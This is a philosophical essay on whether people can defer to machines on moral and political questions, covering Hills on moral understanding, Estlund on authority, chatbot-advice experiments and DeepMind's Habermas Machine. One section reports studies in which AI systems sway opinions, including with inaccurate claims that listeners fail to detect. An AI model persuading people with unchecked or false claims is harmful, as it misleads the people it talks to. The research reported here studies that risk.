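People also differ in how they extend concepts. Some conclude from their concern for dogs that using pigs in medical experiments is wrong, and others don't. Carlsmith acknowledges this and takes no stand on whose philosophy a machine should learn. A machine trained in a slave-owning society might have learned to extend that society's concepts faithfully. It could also have learned to revise inherited views from the society's critics, but someone would have had to decide that it should imitate them.

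Carlsmith allows, however, that much of philosophy may be an extension of clear thinking in general, such as logic, attention to the facts and a preference for simple theories, all of which a machine could learn outside philosophy. The part particular to humans might then be small, though in ethics it could still determine the answer.

### Whether moral knowledge requires feeling

Some people think a machine would lack something more basic than training. Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that a being that has never felt pleasure or pain can't see why pleasure is desirable and pain is not. It could know that people scream, pull their hands away and ask for morphine, and might even predict what they will say about pain, without grasping what is bad about it. If it weren't conscious, it might also be unable to understand consciousness.

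His first reply is that machines learn human judgements from what people write. Present models already describe intense, pointless pain as bad. The case of people born unable to feel physical pain supports him, because they can still learn from others that inflicting it is bad.

However, those people have usually experienced other kinds of suffering, such as grief or fear, while a machine without feelings would have experienced none. Learning from others also works best on questions they have already judged. Suppose doctors can spare a patient a week of severe pain by dulling all her emotions for a year. Few people have had to compare the two, so there is little testimony to copy. Someone who had experienced both would seem better placed to judge, and a machine might have to rely on that person's judgment.

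The other reply is that if moral reflection requires consciousness, people should build conscious machines to do it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even people who believe consciousness depends on what a mind is made of usually accept that the right kind of digital mind could be conscious. But there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in machines, so the developers might not know whether they had succeeded. They would also need to create a being that can suffer so that it could think about suffering, and they would have to decide whether that was permissible without its advice.

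A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* goes further, arguing that nobody can automate philosophy without first formalising thinking, and that this will require progress on consciousness. This seems too strong. Developers had no complete theory of grammar when they trained programs on examples to write grammatical English. They might also train a machine to produce good philosophical arguments without knowing what thinking is. Those arguments would be harder to check, though, than grammar, which any fluent speaker can judge.

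## Relying on a machine's moral or political verdict

For ten years Ada has asked a machine about medicine, money and law, and every answer that anyone could check has been right. On moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, it has given the usual answer. She now asks it whether eating meat is wrong. It says yes but gives no reasons. Ada has eaten meat all her life and doesn't see what is wrong with it. Should she accept the machine's answer and stop?

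Relying on a machine's moral or political verdict would be moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because a source says so, without grasping the reasons for it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses the same case with a friend instead of a machine. Nobody minds if you trust your friend about whether animals can suffer, but many people feel that you should make up your own mind about whether you may eat them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) credits this example to the philosopher Sarah McGrath.

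Some requests for moral help are requests for facts or for a less biased opinion. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a man who has decided to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar and asks a friend which one that is. It also describes a teacher who fears he will mark a disruptive student's paper too harshly and asks a colleague what grade it deserves. Few people would object if a reliable machine replaced the friend or the colleague. Ada's case is harder because she is asking for the moral judgment itself.

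### What deference leaves out

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that Ada could come to know from someone else that eating meat is wrong. But she thinks Ada would still lack moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong.

Hills describes understanding as a set of six abilities. Suppose eating meat is wrong because farming causes animals great suffering for the sake of a small pleasure. If Ada understands why eating meat is wrong, she can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason, and she can give the reason when told the conclusion. She can also do the last two in similar cases.

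Ada can't use the machine's verdict to settle similar cases, such as whether she may eat oysters, eggs from a neighbour's hens or meat grown from cells. She could ask the machine each time, but then she would depend on it for every new case. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one.

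Deference also affects how much credit Ada deserves. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth, because he does the right thing for the right reason. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change just because someone told him to. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to whatever makes the action right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer. In her view his action is right but has no moral worth, and the same would be true of Ada's if she gave up meat because of the machine's verdict.

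### Recognising a moral expert

In most subjects, deferring to an expert seems normal. If a geographer tells you that Tartu is in Estonia, you can take her word for it. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, asks why ethics should be different if moral realism is true. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and some of them are hard to see, then some people are presumably better at seeing them. Relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on the geographer.

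Moral experts are harder to identify independently than geographers, as McGrath points out. Ada can check a geographer's claim about Estonia by looking at a map or going there. But to test a supposed moral expert, she has to compare the expert's verdicts with moral judgments she already trusts, which will usually be her own. The machine's record in medicine is evidence that it is good at medicine. Its agreement with her on easy moral questions is some evidence that it is good at ethics, but by the same standard its disagreement with her about meat is evidence that it isn't.

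She can't solve this problem by listing what makes someone a moral expert and checking whether the machine qualifies. Cholbi argues that the conditions for moral expertise depend on moral theory. A utilitarian, for example, would want an expert to be good at comparing amounts of suffering, while a Kantian would care more about whether the expert can tell when someone is using another person as a mere means. They could examine the same machine and disagree about whether it qualifies.

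Hills thinks the difficulty of finding experts explains only part of our unease. Ada only needs a source that is right about meat, not one that is right about everything. If moral disagreement is a reason to doubt the machine, it is also a reason for Ada to doubt herself, so it can't explain why she should prefer her own judgment.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that we are suspicious of people who defer about morality because we assume they are deferring to an equal, someone with the same facts and an equally clear head. If that is right, deferring to a machine that really is better than we are at ethics is not wrong in principle, but Ada would face the problem of knowing that it is better.

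### When acting rightly matters more

Deferring may be the best thing Ada can do, even if she would lose something by it. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is valuable and that testimony gives us, at best, knowledge rather than understanding. But it argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring a reliable source wouldn't give us any more understanding.

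If the machine is right, Ada wrongs animals every week she keeps eating meat while trying to work out why. A pig benefits just as much from being spared by someone who hasn't understood the argument. She could stop eating meat now and look for the reasons later. Hills herself says that some people should do what a wiser person tells them, much as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't try to drink moderately.

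Hills also discusses a case by Karen Jones that supports deference. Peter is committed to avoiding sexism but bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. When women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. Ada may be in a similar position. She enjoys meat and would have to give it up if she found that eating it was wrong, so her judgment may be no more impartial than that of the teacher with the disruptive student.

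The philosopher Paulina Sliwa goes further and defends moral testimony in general. According to Hills, Sliwa thinks some of the usual examples seem odd only because the person in them doesn't know something basic, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people. That ignorance is disturbing, but there is nothing wrong with asking someone.

Another objection is that deference is bad for a person's character. Robert Howell argues that someone who accepts a moral claim on trust may lack the feelings and motives that should go with it. Ada might believe that eating meat is wrong and still feel nothing when she passes a butcher's window. Hills replies that people who reach a moral view by intuition can also fail to care about it, and that a true belief is a reasonable place to start.

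Ada could also ask the machine for its reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give a person moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. Current language models will give reasons for almost anything, but these help Ada only if she can tell good reasons from bad ones.

### The adviser and the Socratic assistant

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose a machine that gives moral advice based on the user's own values, rather than simply issuing verdicts. The user would tell it what she cares about, and it would gather the facts and work out what she should do by those standards. If she wanted to cause as little animal suffering as possible, for example, it might warn her against replacing beef with chicken, because a cow provides as much meat as many chickens.

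This design lets Ada keep her own values and helps her apply them consistently. It also avoids the need to find a moral expert, since the adviser only has to be an expert on facts and consequences. But it would work just as well for the slave-owner, helping him run his plantation according to his principles. Ada's values may also be too vague for a machine to apply. If she cares about both animals and family traditions, someone has to decide how much weight each gets at Christmas dinner, and if the machine sets those weights, it is no longer just applying her values.

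Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose a Socratic assistant that would question Ada without telling her what to conclude. It might ask whether she would accept the same treatment for dogs and, if not, how a dog differs from a pig. Answering gives her practice in the abilities that make up moral understanding, and any conclusion she reaches is her own.

Working through an assistant's questions takes time, and Ada may end up with a worse answer than the machine could have given her. An assistant that only asks questions can also steer her. Asking about dogs is likely to make her more doubtful about eating meat, while asking whether a poor family may hunt deer to get through the winter is likely to make her less so. Ada would probably notice if a machine told her what to think, but she might not notice that it had chosen which questions to ask.

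### How people respond to moral advice from a chatbot

The hope behind both designs is that people will think about a machine's advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested what people do with such advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers gave arguments for the sacrifice and others against it. They kept three of each kind.

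They then recruited 1,851 Americans online and gave each of them one of two versions of the trolley dilemma. In one, you can divert the trolley towards the one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging, each participant read one of the six answers. They attributed the same answers to ChatGPT, described as a chatbot, in half the conditions and to "a moral advisor" in the other half.

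The researchers analysed the 767 participants who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. In both dilemmas, participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it than if they had read one against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

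Participants didn't realise how much the advice had affected them. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without it. Some of them must have been right, since the advice will have matched what many people already thought. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have given similar answers when asked how they would have judged on their own. Instead, their answers still depended on which advice they had read. Only 67 percent thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

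The experiment gave every participant advice, so it can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice or those against it had more effect. The researchers left out people who failed the memory questions, as they had announced in advance, but this removed 59 percent of the sample and could have distorted the result if, for instance, people who rejected the advice were more likely to forget it. The dilemmas were also imaginary, and nobody had anything at stake.

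Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, later found a similar effect. Across two studies with 1,925 participants in total, ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. The advice had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who worry a lot about making mistakes were more easily influenced, but people who trusted AI more were not.

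Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgment because its advice is inconsistent. Inconsistent advice is unreliable, since two opposite answers to the same question can't both be right, but consistent advice could do more harm. If a chatbot argues for sacrificing one person to save others half the time and against it the other half, its effects on public opinion largely cancel out, whereas a chatbot that always makes the same mistake pushes everyone in the same direction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* notes that users send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day, so any moral leaning it has might affect a whole society's morality.

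### Why persuasion is not evidence of truth

The trolley advice was a single short text, and a chatbot that can reply to objections may be far more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 preprint since revised, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

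In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. Among the human persuaders, ordinary online workers could earn a £10 bonus, and the others could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

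| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points afterwards.

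The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also found factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener, though at least one study found that tailoring helped a lot.

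Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with people's sense that they had learned a lot. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't vary accuracy at random, but they suggest that listeners couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

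An argument's success at persuading people is evidence for its conclusion only if the argument would have been less likely to persuade them had the conclusion been false. Suppose a chatbot persuades 60 percent of listeners when it argues for something true and 55 percent when it argues for something false. If you thought a claim was as likely to be true as false, learning that the chatbot had persuaded someone of it should raise your confidence only from 50 to about 52 percent. If the chatbot were equally persuasive either way, you would learn nothing about whether the claim was true. ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem moved people towards opposite conclusions, at least one of which must have been wrong.

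This is a problem for Ada's plan to ask the machine for its reasons. On Hills's account, nobody can understand why something is wrong on the basis of a false reason. If the machine gave Ada 37 claims about farming in a quarter of an hour and she couldn't check them, she would be deferring to it on 37 factual claims instead of one moral claim, though she would probably feel that she had learned a great deal. The factual claims would at least be ones that someone could check.

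Persuasion can also lead people to do good things. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Someone who thinks acting rightly matters more than understanding why might welcome this. But apart from what the AI had told them, the people who gave more were no better able to tell whether the charity deserved the money than those who gave less.

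When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to change a person's politics permanently, but many people talk to chatbots every day.

### Being right and being in charge

Someone who gives up meat because of a machine's verdict against it is deciding only for themselves. A government that banned meat for the same reason would be imposing the verdict on people who had never accepted it. To do that, it would need legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others.

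The political philosopher David Estlund thinks that knowing the right answer doesn't give anyone the right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what should be done, but he calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that these people should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent.

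Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund has to find another basis for its authority. His argument against rule by experts goes roughly like this:

1. A justification for forcing people to obey has to be acceptable from every qualified point of view.
2. Some points of view are disqualified, such as the view that one's own race should rule the others. But a point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken.
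3. People with qualified points of view can doubt that a supposed expert really is one.
4. So even a genuine expert doesn't have authority just because of her expertise.

He illustrates this with religion. Even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, a citizen could doubt that a machine was right about meat without being crazy or vicious, particularly if nobody could check its answer.

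Estlund thinks democracy needs more than fairness to be legitimate. If fairness were enough, we could replace elections with coin tosses, which are just as fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury trial. We respect a verdict partly because trials are reasonably good at distinguishing the guilty from the innocent, but the verdict binds us even when it is wrong. A jailer who is sure that a prisoner is innocent isn't allowed to release him. If a machine with an excellent record concluded that the prisoner was innocent, the jailer still wouldn't have the authority to release him, but the machine's conclusion might be a good reason for a court to reopen the case.

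### Can better results justify authority?

Instrumentalists reply that the point of political authority is to get good results. Suppose that 3,000 people a year die on the roads under rules made by an elected parliament, and that only 1,000 would die under rules made by a machine. Keeping parliament's rules out of respect for people who wrongly doubt the machine would then mean 2,000 more deaths a year, which seems hard to justify.

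This is a strong objection when people agree on the goal and can check the results. After a few years of falling deaths, it would be hard to reasonably doubt that the machine was good at preventing them, so Estlund's third step would be much weaker. But the roads would be safest if nobody drove, so people also have to decide how much freedom to give up for each life saved. That is a normative question, and the machine's record of preventing deaths gives doubters much less reason to accept its answer.

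*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a different argument for rule by the well-informed, from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He claims that ignorant and irrational voters aren't entitled to exercise power over everyone else, rather than that experts are entitled to rule. Excluding those voters, he argues, would be less unjust than letting everyone vote. If he is right, Estlund's question about what makes the expert boss also applies to the majority. But even if some voters should lose their power, it doesn't follow that a machine should get it. Someone would also have to decide who counts as ignorant, and citizens could reasonably disagree about that too.

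Estlund's own theory may also leave more room for machines than he intends. He holds that an authority can bind people who never consented to it if refusing consent would have been wrong, and that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a reasonably reliable jury system. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this would bind people to whichever procedure reaches the best decisions, democratic or not. If refusing a fairly reliable jury is wrong, refusing a more reliable machine would seem at least as wrong. Estlund can answer that the procedure must also be acceptable from every qualified point of view. But some apparently reasonable people object to majority rule too, so he needs to explain why their objections don't defeat democracy.

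*Authority and Expertise* suggests a test that doesn't depend on what everyone can accept. An expert's authority can be justified because it makes up for the unreliability of the people who obey, but it does this only if they don't face a very similar problem when they try to obey. If citizens are bad at judging tax policy, for example, they may be just as bad at judging which of several machines gives good advice about it. This is McGrath's problem of finding the moral expert, except that a mistake now affects everyone.

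Letting the better judge decide may not lead to better results. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund hasn't ruled out every form of rule by experts, but notes that the available options can depend on who is choosing. Suppose a machine picks the best budget that residents would tolerate from a machine, worth 80 on some agreed scale. Residents might tolerate a wider range of budgets from a council they had elected. The council could then choose the second-best budget open to it, and that budget could still be worth 85.

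Governments can also give a machine a limited job without letting it rule, as in the American system for allocating kidneys. In the early 2000s the system was meant to consider how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain, the two considerations that divided Ada and Ben. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, critics worried that it discriminated against older people and ignored how urgent each case was. After public consultations with patients, doctors and others, a new algorithm that weighs ten variables replaced it. Because the people affected had a say in the new algorithm, it has a better claim to legitimacy than one a programmer had written alone, though the process took 20 years.

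### The Habermas Machine

A machine might shorten such a process by helping people to find a position they can share. Researchers at Google DeepMind built one for this purpose and named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could discuss a question under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Each group, typically of five people, worked through questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

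1. Each person privately writes a short statement of opinion.
2. One language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The program combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects the drafts that do best.
4. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's statement.
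5. Each person privately writes a criticism of it. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
6. Each person chooses between the winning original and the winning revision.

The voting rule in step 3 has to handle nearly identical drafts. Suppose three people in a group of five want a compromise and two want a blunt refusal. If there are three versions of the compromise and everyone votes only for their favourite, each version might get one vote, and the refusal would win with two. The machine's rule uses complete rankings and prevents near-copies from splitting the vote this way, although by Arrow's theorem no rule of this kind can satisfy every condition we might want.

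To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 six-person groups to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human mediator's 44 percent. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers corrected for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a trained diplomat.

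The discussions also brought people closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. One person changing sides can therefore add 40 points, and the average rise of about 8 points is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. When participants only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator, agreement didn't change. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the benefit may come more from mediation than from the machine.

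The machine took minority opinions into account. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average. According to the researchers' analysis of the texts, its opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's.

The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements caused these shifts.

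The Habermas Machine avoids the expert/boss fallacy because it only drafts statements, which people criticise, rank and can reject. But it can still be an unfair mediator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who don't write standard English, so the drafts they would have liked may never reach the group. It also says that participants may find it hard to trust a process they can't inspect. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends, but participants who write to a machine in private don't have to face the people they disagree with.

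A group can also agree on something false or useless. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. Their online assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. Because the machine is designed to find statements that people will endorse, it may favour vague ones. For example, almost everyone can accept that asylum policy should be fair and firm, but an official couldn't use that statement to decide whom to admit.

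Estlund holds that a procedure must have some tendency to reach good decisions before its results can bind anyone. The experiments measured how much people liked the statements and how far their opinions converged, but not whether the procedure tends to reach good decisions. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair discussion even if they still disagree with parts of it. Such endorsement benefits people who have to live together.

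But a statement that is fair to everyone in the discussion can still be unfair to people outside it. The people who discussed asylum policy were British residents, and most of those the policy would keep out took no part. If Ada took her question about meat to five people who all enjoy eating it, they might all agree that she can carry on, and the machine would include only their opinions and none from the animals.
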